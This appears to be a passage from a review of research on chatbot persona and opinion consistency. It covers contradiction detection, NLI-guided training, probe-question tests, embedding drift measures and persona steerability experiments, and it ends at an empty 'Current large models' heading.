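The contradictions in Dialogue NLI come from a fixed set of swaps and concern the facts and tastes in a persona. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) wanted a classifier that would also detect other contradictions in ordinary conversation. For *I like fish, especially dolphins*, they showed online workers part of a real dialogue and asked them to continue it so that the last message contradicted something the same speaker had said. The workers also marked the messages it contradicted.

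The DECODE dataset contains 17,713 dialogues in which a speaker contradicts themselves and an equal number without contradictions. In one of the contradictory dialogues, a speaker hears that a meal consisted of Brussels sprouts and liver, answers "Oh, disgusting", and later says that it sounds delicious. For the tuning and test portions, the researchers kept only contradictions that three other workers all recognised.

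DECODE tests self-consistency rather than adherence to a persona, because it compares a speaker's last message only with earlier messages in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues compared two ways of reading a dialogue. A classifier could take in the whole conversation at once, or it could compare the last message with each earlier message by the same speaker and report the highest probability of a contradiction:

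P(contradiction) = max over i of f(uᵢ, last message)

The table shows the accuracy of classifiers built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Half of the dialogues in each test contained a contradiction, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | What the classifier reads | Dialogues written by people | Conversations with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue NLI | Whole dialogue | 57.2% | 60.3% |
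| Dialogue NLI | Pairs of messages | 76.5% | 75.3% |
| DECODE | Whole dialogue | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| DECODE | Pairs of messages | 93.2% | 84.7% |

The classifier that read whole dialogues performed best until it was tested on real chatbots. Nie and colleagues found a likely reason when they removed contradictions from dialogues by deleting the messages that the last one contradicted. The whole-dialogue classifier correctly labelled only 34% of these dialogues as free of contradiction, against 78% for the classifier that read pairs of messages. It had apparently learned the typical features of deliberately contradictory messages, without checking them against the rest of the conversation.

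A classifier that reads messages in pairs can also miss relevant context. It compares "Oh, disgusting" with the later praise for Brussels sprouts and liver, but it isn't given the other speaker's message that named the food. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't link a pronoun to something the other person mentioned.

Contradictions are much rarer in practice than in a balanced test. In the full conversations with chatbots, people had marked 381 of 8,933 messages as contradictions. The best classifier found 74% of them, but only 24% of the messages it flagged were real contradictions, so it flagged about 900 messages wrongly and 283 correctly. Averages over a whole chatbot were more useful, since they correlated at 0.81 with the contradiction rates that people reported.

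### Training a chatbot on the classifier's verdicts

A score that can rank replies can also guide training. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Their reward was

0.4 × naturalness + 0.6 × (strongest entailment − strongest contradiction)

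An NLI classifier produced the second part by comparing the reply with every persona sentence. Another classifier produced the naturalness score by estimating the probability that a person had written the reply.

Training raised the share of replies that entailed part of the persona from 13% to 19%, and lowered the share that contradicted it from 12% to 6%. Without the naturalness reward, contradictions still fell to 7%, but the replies became less fluent and less varied than before the training.

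Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, skipped the classifier and trained on the labels in Dialogue NLI. For sensible replies, they used ordinary training, which raises the probability of each word. For contradictory ones, they added a penalty

−Σ log(1 − P(word | everything before it))

which grows as the model gives the words of the bad reply a higher probability. The penalty applies to every word. If "I love Pulp Fiction" contradicts the persona, training pushes down the title along with "love", and has to rely on good examples to push the title back up.

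After any such training, the classifier is a weak test of the result, since the chatbot may have learned to produce contradictory replies that the classifier fails to flag. Nie and colleagues found a similar problem even without training. They used their classifier to steer BlenderBot, a chatbot from 2020, away from contradictory replies when choosing among a few dozen that it had generated. The share of replies that the classifier flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share that human judges considered contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%.

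Song and colleagues recognised the problem and tested their chatbot with a different classifier from the one used to train it. But both classifiers were trained on Dialogue NLI, so if its labels treat indirect opinions as neutral, both would tend to make that mistake. Five people also rated the consistency of the chatbots' replies directly, but they found most replies neutral, and the sample was too small to show a significant difference between the chatbots. The evidence for a gain in consistency therefore comes from the second classifier, although the raters scored the trained chatbot highest for the overall quality of its replies.

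*SimOAP* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) chose replies in a similar way on a larger scale. It generated 2,000 replies to each message, kept the 100 whose words best matched the conversation, and picked the one that an NLI classifier scored as most likely to entail part of the persona. With a chatbot based on GPT-2, the average C score rose from 0.145 to 0.836. Lin and colleagues had found a score of 0.33 for people, though the two tests used different classifiers.

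Zhou and colleagues also computed the C score with a second classifier, trained on Dialogue NLI. This time, human ratings moved in the same direction as the C score, with three students judging 17% of the replies consistent before the selection and 68% after it. However, the students had to mark replies that were irrelevant to the persona as inconsistent, so mentioning the persona improved a reply's rating, just as it improves the C score.

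Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, tried to improve consistency without NLI labels, and used Dialogue NLI and the C score only for evaluation. To show the problem with existing chatbots, they gave the example of a persona with short blonde hair. The model gave "blonde" a probability of about 1 in 460 in the correct reply, but gave "brown" about 1 in 17 in a contradictory one. It was producing common phrases largely regardless of the persona, much as Galetzka's model tended to write "not" whatever its profile said.

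Their remedy was an imaginary listener who tries to guess which of three personas the chatbot has. As the chatbot writes, it favours words that would help the listener guess correctly:

P(word) ∝ P(listener picks the right persona)^α × P(word according to the original chatbot)

With BlenderBot, the share of top choices that contradicted the persona fell from 42% to 20%. In a test with an older chatbot, human ratings of consistency rose from 0.44 to 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1.

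The exponent α sets how much weight the listener gets, and raising it too far produced nonsense. One persona was a construction worker who enjoyed building houses and had five very special cats. At α = 10, the chatbot wrote that "construction workers earn 5 cats so building houses affords us special pets". The sentence refers to every line of the persona, so it might well get a higher C score than a sensible answer.

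### Positive, negative and neutral personas

Jun and Lee (2025), in *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, applied the C score to newer models. They used a sentiment classifier to sort the persona sentences in ConvAI2, a later version of PersonaChat, and found 2,691 positive, 1,006 negative and 2,429 neutral or weak ones. They combined these into characters whose sentences were all positive, all negative or mixed. Four models then wrote a total of about 58,000 conversations between pairs of characters.

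Jun and Lee realised that a high C score can hide contradictions. They therefore added a contradiction ratio:

contradictions / (contradictions + entailments)

This measure is one minus the precision that Galetzka and colleagues used for KOMODIS, except that a classifier does the counting. GPT-4o also rated each dialogue's consistency with the personas from 1 to 5. Each cell below gives the result for two negative characters, then for two positive ones.

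| Model | C score | Contradiction ratio | GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.444 / 0.428 | 14.7% / 9.8% | 4.27 / 4.44 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.520 / 0.452 | 13.5% / 8.8% | 4.55 / 4.67 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.778 / 0.595 | 9.9% / 5.8% | 4.36 / 4.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.423 / 0.465 | 13.6% / 7.6% | 4.35 / 4.45 |

In three of the four models, the negative characters had higher C scores than the positive ones, even though their contradiction ratio was at least one and a half times as high. Jun and Lee attribute this to the models overemphasising negative personas. The models mentioned these personas more often, which produced more contradictions but even more entailments. GPT-4o rated the positive characters slightly higher every time.

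This fits the earlier evidence that chatbots approve of films by default, and suggests that a persona with many dislikes may be harder to play. The evidence is weak, though, because a negative persona sentence, such as one about losing a job, isn't necessarily an opinion, and none of these results isolate opinions about named entities.

The models also wrote both sides of each conversation in a single output, so they could mix up the two characters. When Jun and Lee gave each character its own prompt and generated one message at a time, the contradiction ratio of a small Llama model fell from 15.0% to 7.9%, but that of a small Qwen model fell only from 11.7% to 10.5%. Jun and Lee ran this check on the original ConvAI2 profiles, so it doesn't show whether the gap between negative and positive characters would remain.

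To test neutral personas, Jun and Lee gave each character a single persona sentence and divided the sentences into nine levels from very negative to very positive. C scores were lowest near the middle, and they conclude that neutral personas lead to worse dialogues. But a low C score can mean either that the model contradicted the persona or that it hardly mentioned it, and they report no contradiction ratios for this test. Leaving out a character's only trait is not much of a failure if the trait is mundane.

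### From classifiers to model judges

Model judges, such as the GPT-4o judge Jun and Lee used, now do most of this scoring, including over many turns. They can resolve pronouns and infer that someone who walked out of the cinema probably disliked the film. Small NLI classifiers are still useful for simpler tasks. Jun and Lee, for example, used one to keep conflicting sentences out of the same persona.

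A judge's instructions can still lead it to reward reciting the persona, as the C score does. Jun and Lee told GPT-4o to give a dialogue 5 if it reflected every persona sentence, 4 if it missed one and 3 if it missed two. Under those rules, a chatbot that brought up its job, its cats and its love of musicals in a conversation about Pulp Fiction would score higher than one that only explained why it disliked the film.

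## Tests that question the chatbot about what it said or was told

Classifiers and model judges can score only what a chatbot happens to say, and chatbots seldom contradict themselves in ordinary chat. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Inquiries about History*, had student volunteers talk naturally to four chatbots and found one contradiction per two conversations on average. Each conversation took about four minutes to hold and another minute to check, so finding one contradiction took about ten minutes of human work.

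Researchers can provoke contradictions more quickly with probe questions, which they ask only to test what a chatbot says. Chatbots tend to contradict themselves when asked about something they have already mentioned. In an example from Li and colleagues, a person asked the chatbot DialoGPT which movies it liked most, and it answered "The Unforgiven from Metallica", which is a song. When the person asked what it thought of The Unforgiven, it replied that it had never heard of it.

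People seldom ask each other to repeat themselves, so *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (Sato, Akama and colleagues, 2024) uses follow-up questions, which ask for more detail about an earlier statement. The researchers found these questions in existing conversations by having a language model estimate how much less likely each question became when they deleted the earlier statement. In one conversation, a speaker had hurt a toe doing ballet, and the other asked whether they practised often. One model, answering for the injured speaker, said it didn't do ballet and had only been watching a performance.

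Sato and colleagues gave 4,350 such conversations to eight models, including ChatGPT. At least two of three annotators found a contradiction in 10,503 of the replies, or about 30%. In the full conversations that Nie and colleagues examined, people marked only 4% of messages as contradictions. The two studies used different models, and Sato's group picked the conversations with the strongest follow-up questions, but a gap that large suggests that the questions affect how often models contradict themselves.

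### Questions about an earlier reply

Li and colleagues automated the questioning with a method called Addressing Inquiries about History (AIH). Two chatbots talk to each other for up to 15 turns, so no person has to take part. After each reply by the chatbot under test, a program looks for named entities, including people, places and dates. In "I would love to visit New York next year", it finds "New York" and "next year".

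A second program writes a question about each entity. For "New York", it writes "Where would you like to visit next year?" AIH picks one question at random, asks the chatbot, and runs an NLI classifier on the answer and the original reply. If the classifier's contradiction score is above 0.15, the answer counts as a contradiction. The chatbots then continue as if nobody had asked the question.

The researchers collected at least 200 conversations for each pairing of the four chatbots.

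| Chatbot tested | Questions per conversation | Contradictions per conversation | Share of answers that were contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plato | 5.4 | 1.4 | 26% |
| DialoGPT | 2.1 | 0.7 | 33% |
| DialoFlow | 4.4 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Blender | 6.4 | 2.7 | 43% |

DialoGPT had the fewest contradictions per conversation, but only because it seldom named anything the program could ask about. Plato contradicted itself in a smaller share of its answers than DialoGPT did. Three experts who tried to make the chatbots contradict themselves ranked them in the same order as the last column, although the classifier agreed only moderately with human annotators about individual answers. The percentages also depend on the cutoff. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.5 would have lowered the contradiction rate in the human-annotated answers from 36% to 24%.

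On average, AIH found about 1.6 contradictions per conversation, three times as many as in the volunteers' chats. The questions probably explain most of the difference, but in AIH the chatbot was also talking to another chatbot instead of a person.

AIH measures self-consistency, so it can't show whether an opinion was the assigned one. Its questions also have the wrong form for testing opinions. In the New York example, the attitude (the speaker would like to go) is in the question, and the name is the answer. To test an opinion, the question should give the name and the answer should be the attitude, as when someone asked DialoGPT about The Unforgiven. AIH also doesn't cover opinions without a name in them, such as "Crime films bore me".

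Kim and colleagues argue that a chatbot can answer a series of unrelated questions by looking up its profile each time, so they build each question on the chatbot's earlier answers. In their illustration, a chatbot says it is a full-time professor at Berkeley who taught a particular course. When later asked whether the post is full-time, it says it is an adjunct.

After 40 such questions, the researchers repeated ten basic ones from the beginning, such as those about age and children. This should have been easy, since the first answers were still in the conversation, and most of the eight groups of chatbots did about as well as people or better. Three did much worse, and one chatbot changed its year of birth from 1999 to 1944. When the researchers asked the same ten questions in a new conversation, the share of matching answers ranged from 31% to 92% across groups. A designer could check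 opinions the same way, because an assigned opinion is part of the prompt or the training and should reappear in a new conversation, while an improvised one may not.

### Facts from the persona and facts from the conversation

AIH's questions cover only the chatbot's own replies. In *What Was Your Name Again?*, Lotfi, De Bruyn and colleagues (2022) built ConsisTest, whose questions also cover the persona, from 1,000 PersonaChat conversations. Programs turned persona sentences and factual messages into yes/no and open questions, and the researchers kept 3,125 after checking them by hand. They inserted each question either directly after the fact it was about or two turns later.

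During the checking, they removed open questions that had several possible answers. For a persona that loves cats, they kept "Do you love cats?" but not "What animal do you love?", because the persona may love dogs too. Open questions about tastes often have this weakness, which is another reason to name the film when testing an opinion of it.

Lotfi and colleagues found that NLI alone was a poor way to score the answers. Their classifier labelled "They are called winter" as agreeing with "My cats are called snow and winter". It labelled "they are called snow and puffy" a contradiction, but switched to neutral when they added "I love them a lot". It also had difficulty with "yes I'm married" as an answer to "Are you single?", because "I'm married" matches the persona but the "yes" is wrong.

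They therefore combined three methods. For yes/no questions, fixed rules check short answers such as "yes" or "I do", and an NLI classifier checks the rest. For open questions, the score is the share of expected keywords in the answer, or zero if the classifier finds a contradiction. The average scores were close to human scores. The precision score for KOMODIS leaves out neutral mentions, but this method gives zero for an evasive answer such as "I don't know", since the fact is always in the chatbot's input.

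The researchers tested BART-base, a small model they trained on PersonaChat. On open questions it scored 0.86 for facts from the persona but only 0.35 for facts from the conversation. They then changed the model's input to find out why.

| What the model received with the question | Persona facts, open | Persona facts, yes/no | Conversation facts, open | Conversation facts, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
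| Persona and conversation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Only the relevant fact | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Conversation fact added at the end of the persona | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Conversation fact added at the start of the persona | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

When the model received only the relevant fact, it answered both kinds of question about equally well (second row), so questions about the conversation were not simply harder.

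In the last two rows, the researchers rewrote the conversation fact as a plain sentence, placed it in the persona and hid the original message. With the sentence at the end of the persona, the score on open questions rose from 0.35 to 0.66, but this step changed both wording and position, so it can't separate their effects. Moving the same sentence to the very start of the input, which changed only its position, raised the score to 0.79. The scores for persona facts fell, as would happen if the new sentence had taken the best position.

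One possible reason is that speakers in the training conversations talk more about the first lines of their persona. Lotfi and colleagues tested this by training a model on personas with their sentences shuffled, but the scores hardly changed.

For a model like this one, a designer should state an assigned opinion in a short, plain sentence at the start of the prompt. Opinions that the chatbot makes up during the conversation are more likely to get lost. But BART-base has 140 million parameters, and the researchers gave it at most six earlier messages. Current models are far larger and take much longer inputs, so the effect could differ in size and perhaps even in direction.

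On yes/no questions about its persona, the model was wrong 12% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" and 35% of the time when it was "no". Most of the errors were in the "yes" or "no" itself, as in "yes I work at a school" in reply to "do you work at a bar?" A persona who dislikes Pulp Fiction has to answer "no" to "Do you like Pulp Fiction?", so a test that only asked that question could make dislikes seem less reliable than likes. Also asking "Do you dislike Pulp Fiction?" would show whether the chatbot tends to say yes regardless of the question.

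### Asking outside the conversation

Questioning a chatbot during a conversation can change what it says later. If it answers that it dislikes Pulp Fiction, that answer becomes part of its input and may help it stay consistent. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, avoid this by questioning a copy. Before each turn, they send the same model the same persona and the conversation so far, ask their questions, and leave the answers out of the real conversation. They also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero.

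They ask three questions every time, about the persona's values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation. The last one is "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" The chatbot also answers them before the conversation begins, and these first answers are the baseline. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and the drift at turn t is

drift = 1 − cos(u, v)

where u is the embedding of the baseline answer and v is the embedding of the answer at turn t. The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. Drift is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

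Luo and Laban used the measure to compare giving a model an ordinary transcript with role labels and giving it one that relabelled every message from the model's point of view, as its own or its partner's. They ran three conversations of up to 20 messages for each of 50 personas, with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen-Plus playing both sides. Relabelling reduced drift by 0.006 to 0.042, and eight of the nine reductions were statistically significant.

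A reduction of 0.042 could reflect fewer changes of opinion or just more repetitive wording, and Luo and Laban did not check the drift scores against human judgement. They also ask which values guide the persona's decisions "in this situation", and a faithful persona could reasonably answer that differently once the situation has changed.

Drift compares the chatbot's later answers with its first answer, not with the designer's instruction, so, like AIH, it measures only self-consistency. To check whether the chatbot expresses its assigned opinion, a designer would have to compare each answer with that opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues also use questions and answers as one of their measures of consistency.

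### When a reversed opinion looks like a small change

Luo and Laban assume that an answer's embedding stays roughly the same when only the wording changes. A problem at least as serious for opinions is that a single word can reverse an opinion but barely change the embedding. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) give an example in their title, *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*. They report that models for comparing sentences group texts well by topic but struggle to separate opposing views on the same topic.

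*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. With gte-large, one of the nine, the drift formula would give 0.05 for the negation and 0.14 for the paraphrase, so a chatbot that reversed its view would seem more consistent than one that reworded it.

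That example is worse than average. Across a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly identical in meaning, the paraphrase was closer to the original sentence than the negation was 77% of the time. For pairs that people had rated as only roughly equivalent, the negation was closer about half the time. Two honest answers to the same question, given many turns apart, may well be no more alike than those roughly equivalent pairs.

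Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed system that used the same formula to check whether rewritten instructions still meant the same thing. The system raised an alarm if drift exceeded 0.4. Frias tested it on 56 instructions with altered meanings, and it missed all of them because none had a drift above 0.17. For example, drift was 0.04 when "Withhold the study drug" became "Administer the study drug".

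Frias also found that embeddings carry some information about reversals. The tests above mostly compare a reversal that keeps nearly all the words with a paraphrase that replaces many of them. When Frias chose reversals and paraphrases that shared about the same number of words with the original, the two best embedding models ranked the reversal as the bigger change in 79% to 90% of comparisons. But differences in wording usually outweigh the information about reversals, and a chatbot's wording varies freely from one answer to the next.

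Luo and Laban give OpenAI's embeddings as an example of what their measure can use, but neither Cao nor Frias tested them. Even so, there is little reason to rely on embeddings to check a single assigned opinion. A model judge could label each answer as favorable to the film, unfavorable or neither, which would catch a reversal however similar the wording was.

### Answering a question and volunteering an opinion

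Even an answer scored without error shows only what the chatbot says when asked, which can differ from what it says in the rest of a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*. They had five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, play students with high, moderate or low levels of traits associated with ADHD, such as inattention. Each student talked about their school day with a listener for nine turns.

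After every third turn, a copy of the student filled in a questionnaire about itself, much like the probes in SPASM. Three language models that had not seen the persona also rated the student's behaviour in the last three turns. Both scores ran from 0 to 36. The chatbots kept describing themselves as inattentive and impulsive, but showed these traits less as the conversation went on. For students with high levels of the traits, the questionnaire score changed by only 0.1 points between the first and last measurements, while the behaviour rating fell by 4.0. For students with moderate levels, the behaviour rating fell by 2.8.

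This doesn't necessarily mean the persona was fading. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues point out that a conversation can move on to subjects that give a student fewer chances to show the traits. Their results support this explanation, since the rating for high levels fell by only 0.1 points in other conversations where they replaced the listener with fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework. However, they warn that a script like this may itself keep drawing out the behaviour it is meant to measure.

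A questionnaire can also produce a trait that nobody assigned. In a separate experiment, the researchers told some models only "You are a student" and had them describe a typical day. These models scored 18.2 on the questionnaire, about the same as those playing students with moderate levels of the traits, but the raters gave their descriptions only 4.4. A chatbot with no assigned view of Pulp Fiction may likewise give one when asked. Researchers would need to ask the model the same question without the persona to find out whether the persona makes any difference.

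Other studies have found similar gaps. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked models how the people they were playing would behave in situations involving trust, and then had the models act out those situations. Their behaviour often didn't match their predictions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) gave models personality questionnaires and tests of behaviour. In people, agreeableness goes with a tendency to flatter, and self-control goes with taking fewer risks, but in the models these links were weak or absent.

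None of these studies tested opinions about named entities, and a taste in films may be easier to act on than a personality trait. But a chatbot assigned a dislike of Pulp Fiction could answer every direct question about the film consistently with that opinion and still recommend it to a user who wants a good crime film. Asking for a recommendation is therefore a useful addition to direct questions, because it gives the chatbot a reason to mention the film without asking for its opinion.

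## Experiments on single answers: which assigned stances models express

Probe questions can show whether a chatbot repeats itself, but not which opinions are hard to assign. To find out, researchers give a model many different personas, ask for a single statement or answer in a new conversation, and count how often it expresses the assigned view. Single answers are easy enough to collect by the thousand.

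### Personas that go against type

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) built personas by pairing a demographic group with a stance taken from surveys by the US pollster Pew Research Center. They call a political liberal who wants a much larger military an incongruous persona, because people who identify as liberal are less likely to hold that view. A conservative who wants a larger military is a congruous persona.

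In Pew's data, 44.5% of Americans who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

The researchers chose 60 stances that strongly divided liberals from conservatives, white from black respondents, or men from women, with 20 for each pair. They dropped stances that fewer than 5% of a group held, so the incongruous personas were unusual but not far-fetched. They assigned each stance to personas from both groups in the pair, and also tested it with no demographic.

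Seven models then wrote 50 statements for each persona, or 105,000 in total. The models were GPT-3.5, two sizes of Llama 2-Chat and four versions of Tülu 2, which is also built on Llama 2. GPT-4 read each statement alongside the assigned stance and its opposite, and chose the one that the statement was more likely to support. Its choices mostly matched those of human annotators. The steerability score is

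steerability = statements that support the assigned stance / all statements

| Topic | Stance alone | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% | 4.7 |

The three gaps average 9.7 percentage points. For politics, about 46 of every 50 statements supported the assigned stance for congruous personas, and about 38 did for incongruous ones.

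Each stance was congruous for one group and incongruous for the other, so the demographic caused the gap, not differences in how hard the stances were to write about. Adding a matching demographic to the stance hardly changed the score, but adding a conflicting one lowered it by about 16 points in politics. GPT-3.5 supported its assigned political stance 100% of the time when given only the stance, but 83.5% of the time when the demographic conflicted with it. It had almost no gap on race and gender.

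In a typical failure, the model expresses the opinion common in the demographic instead of the assigned one. For example, a model told to write as a liberal who wants a larger military argues for a smaller one. Liu and colleagues suspect that models overgeneralise from the demographic. They didn't test this directly, but the gap was larger for stances on which the two groups disagreed more, as would be expected if they were right. GPT-4 had to assign every statement to one side, even vague ones, so some statements probably counted as failures because they were unclear rather than because they expressed the opposite opinion.

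A designer who wants a chatbot to express one particular opinion should therefore be careful with the rest of the persona, because a label that seems like harmless background can lead the chatbot to express other opinions associated with it. The designer can safely leave out any such label the character doesn't need.

### Human feedback and the range of views

Steerability also depended on how developers had trained the models. Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards replies people prefer, averaged 90.3%. Two of the Tülu models had only learned to imitate example answers and averaged 81.1%. The other two had also learned from human preferences, through a simpler method called direct preference optimisation, and averaged 87.8%. The comparison within the Tülu family better shows the effect of training method, because Llama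 2-Chat and Tülu 2 learned from different data.

The improvement with RLHF was larger for stances more common among liberals and women than for those more common among conservatives and men.

Models that followed their assigned stances better tended to express a narrower range of views. Liu and colleagues measured this range as the average embedding distance between statements by the same persona, using the same cosine formula as Luo and Laban's drift score. The distance was 0.535 for the larger Tülu model trained only on examples, 0.415 for the larger Llama 2-Chat, and 0.186 for GPT-3.5, the most steerable of the seven models. GPT-3.5's statements also tended to entail one another, so its low distance was not due only to repetitive wording.

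This matters more to researchers simulating a section of the public than to someone designing a single character, although users may tire of a character who always gives the same reason for disliking *Pulp Fiction*.

### Why multiple-choice answers are a poor substitute

Liu and colleagues tested whether a survey, which would be a much easier method, could show which opinions a model resists. They asked each model the original Pew questions without a persona, recorded which of the two opposing stances it preferred, and checked whether it also expressed that stance more reliably when assigned it. It did in 51.5% of cases, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The probability that a model gave to a survey answer explained only 1.8% of the variation in steerability.

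This result is partly reassuring for designers, because a model that prefers one side of an issue may write just as well for the other. But it also means that a survey of the model's own views can't show which assigned opinions it will have trouble expressing.

However, the writing task removed the survey's fixed answers and also added a persona, so the comparison doesn't show how well a multiple-choice test would work if the model received the same persona in both tasks.

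A model that picks its assigned stance on a multiple-choice question may not express it as well in free text. To answer a multiple-choice question, it only has to select a position that someone else has written. In free text it has to come up with the arguments, and it can qualify them, mention both sides or slip into what people in the persona's demographic usually say. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found that the format matters even when the final answer is multiple-choice. They gave Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis. Asking the models to reason in free text before choosing an option systematically changed where the test placed them.

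*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) used both multiple-choice questions and free text to test steering, which changes a model's internal activations instead of its prompt. Steering towards or away from flattery worked in both formats. In free text, however, steering towards refusal slightly lowered the refusal score, from 2.62 to 2.51, and steering towards hallucination raised the hallucination score by as much as steering away from it did. These are behaviours rather than opinions, but the experiment shows that an intervention can pass a multiple-choice test and still have the wrong effect on what a model writes.

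### Measuring the distance from a model's default

The steerability score from Liu and colleagues doesn't account for how the model behaved before it was instructed, so a model that would have praised Joe Biden anyway gets the full score for praising him on instruction. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, compared each model's behaviour before and after the instruction.

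They used 32 traits and views, such as conscientiousness and liberal politics, each with a set of statements for and against. To steer a model, they told it to abide by a few of the statements as principles, for example that it is important to be organised and clean. Then they showed it other statements on the same subject, such as one about taking a haphazard approach to tasks, and asked whether it would say them. The yes and no answers gave an estimate of how strongly the model showed the trait, which they called its profile. For each direction, the steerability index is

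index = (distance from the extreme before − distance from the extreme after) / distance between the two extremes

Suppose a model scores 0.7 for liberal politics on a scale from 0 to 1. One prompt raises the score to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.3. Ignoring uncertainty, which the researchers also took into account, the index is 0.2 for the liberal direction and 0.4 for the opposite direction. If a prompt moves the score in the wrong direction, the index is negative.

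Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. A single statement moved Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 0.16 in the positive direction on political views and 0.51 in the negative direction. Most of the models showed a similar imbalance. They conclude that models resist some changes more than others, but the index can also be low because a model has little room left to move. The model in the example started at 0.7, so it could gain at most 0.3 in the liberal direction.

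Adding more statements usually moved the models further, but not always. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompts of increasing intensity, where the most extreme prompts did not always produce the most extreme answers. The models in that paper rarely hedged under one of the strongly worded prompts, giving neutral answers to only 1.92% of questions, compared with 37.93% without steering.

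The benchmark by Miehling and colleagues tests whether a trait extends to new statements, which is harder than repeating an assigned opinion. It relies on yes and no answers, which they acknowledge only approximate what a model would write. In a small free-text check, they asked Llama 3 8B whether it often started arguments. It first answered that it was an AI assistant without personal opinions. After they gave it a single principle about ignoring other people's needs, it answered that it loved to stir the pot.

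### Training a model to keep unusual views

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, presented a training method for incongruous personas called QuirkyMind. It has three stages:

1. A separate program condenses the persona's background into a list of numbers. A small network converts these into artificial words, which the model reads together with the ordinary text.
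2. The model works through survey questions that a real person has answered. Training alternates between moving its internal representation closer to the person's answer than to the other options, and making the correct wording more probable.
3. A small set of added weights adapts the model to the final task, while its original weights stay fixed.

The main test was to predict the multiple-choice answers of real Pew respondents. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first column, the prompt included only a short background, such as the respondent's political leaning and income.

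| Survey | Prompt only | QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 25.8% | 33.9% |
| Science | 31.4% | 33.1% |
| Religion | 19.2% | 18.5% |
| Politics | 13.8% | 48.4% |
| Methodology | 27.4% | 49.1% |
| Journalism | 24.5% | 40.0% |
| Global | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| Average | 28.8% | 40.7% |

The average gain of about 12 points depends heavily on politics, where the results are unstable. In an intermediate version of the test, with only one earlier answer as context, Llama scored 30.5% with a spread of 23.6 points. Two runs scoring 13.8% and 47.2% would produce that spread. With the prompt alone, all three models in the study scored exactly 13.8% on politics, and Mistral scored 47.2% after training. These matching scores suggest that the models chose the same option for nearly everyone, and that part of the gain came from switching to a more popular option.

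Llama's trained score of 48.4% on politics also conflicts with another table in the paper, which splits the respondents into congruous and incongruous groups. In that table, the trained model scored 17.9% and 12.3% on politics, which can't average 48.4%. If the lower figures are correct, Llama's overall accuracy after training was about 36%, a gain of 7 points.

The same split between typical and atypical answers is the best guide to whether QuirkyMind helps with incongruous personas in particular. With the prompt alone, Llama correctly predicted 28.6% of the answers that were typical of the respondent's group and 28.4% of the atypical ones. After training, it predicted 35.4% and 33.9%. The gap widened slightly in all three models, so the method improved predictions in general, but not more for atypical answers.

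These figures aren't comparable to the 75.9% from Liu and colleagues, whose prompts stated the persona's stance, so the model only had to express it. Chu and colleagues' basic prompt leaves the stance out, so a wrong answer is a wrong guess about the person's stance rather than a failure to follow instructions. The nearly equal scores before training suggest that the models made little use of the background. A model that relied on stereotypes would have done much better on the typical answers than on the others.

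Chu and colleagues also had the models write free text, but scored it for overlap with reference wording and for variety of vocabulary. Neither score shows whether the text supported the right stance. On simple PersonaChat profiles, ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.9% accuracy and QuirkyMind 97.6%, so QuirkyMind has no clear benefit for personas without conflicts. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger models follow prompts better and may gain less from special training.

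### Current large models

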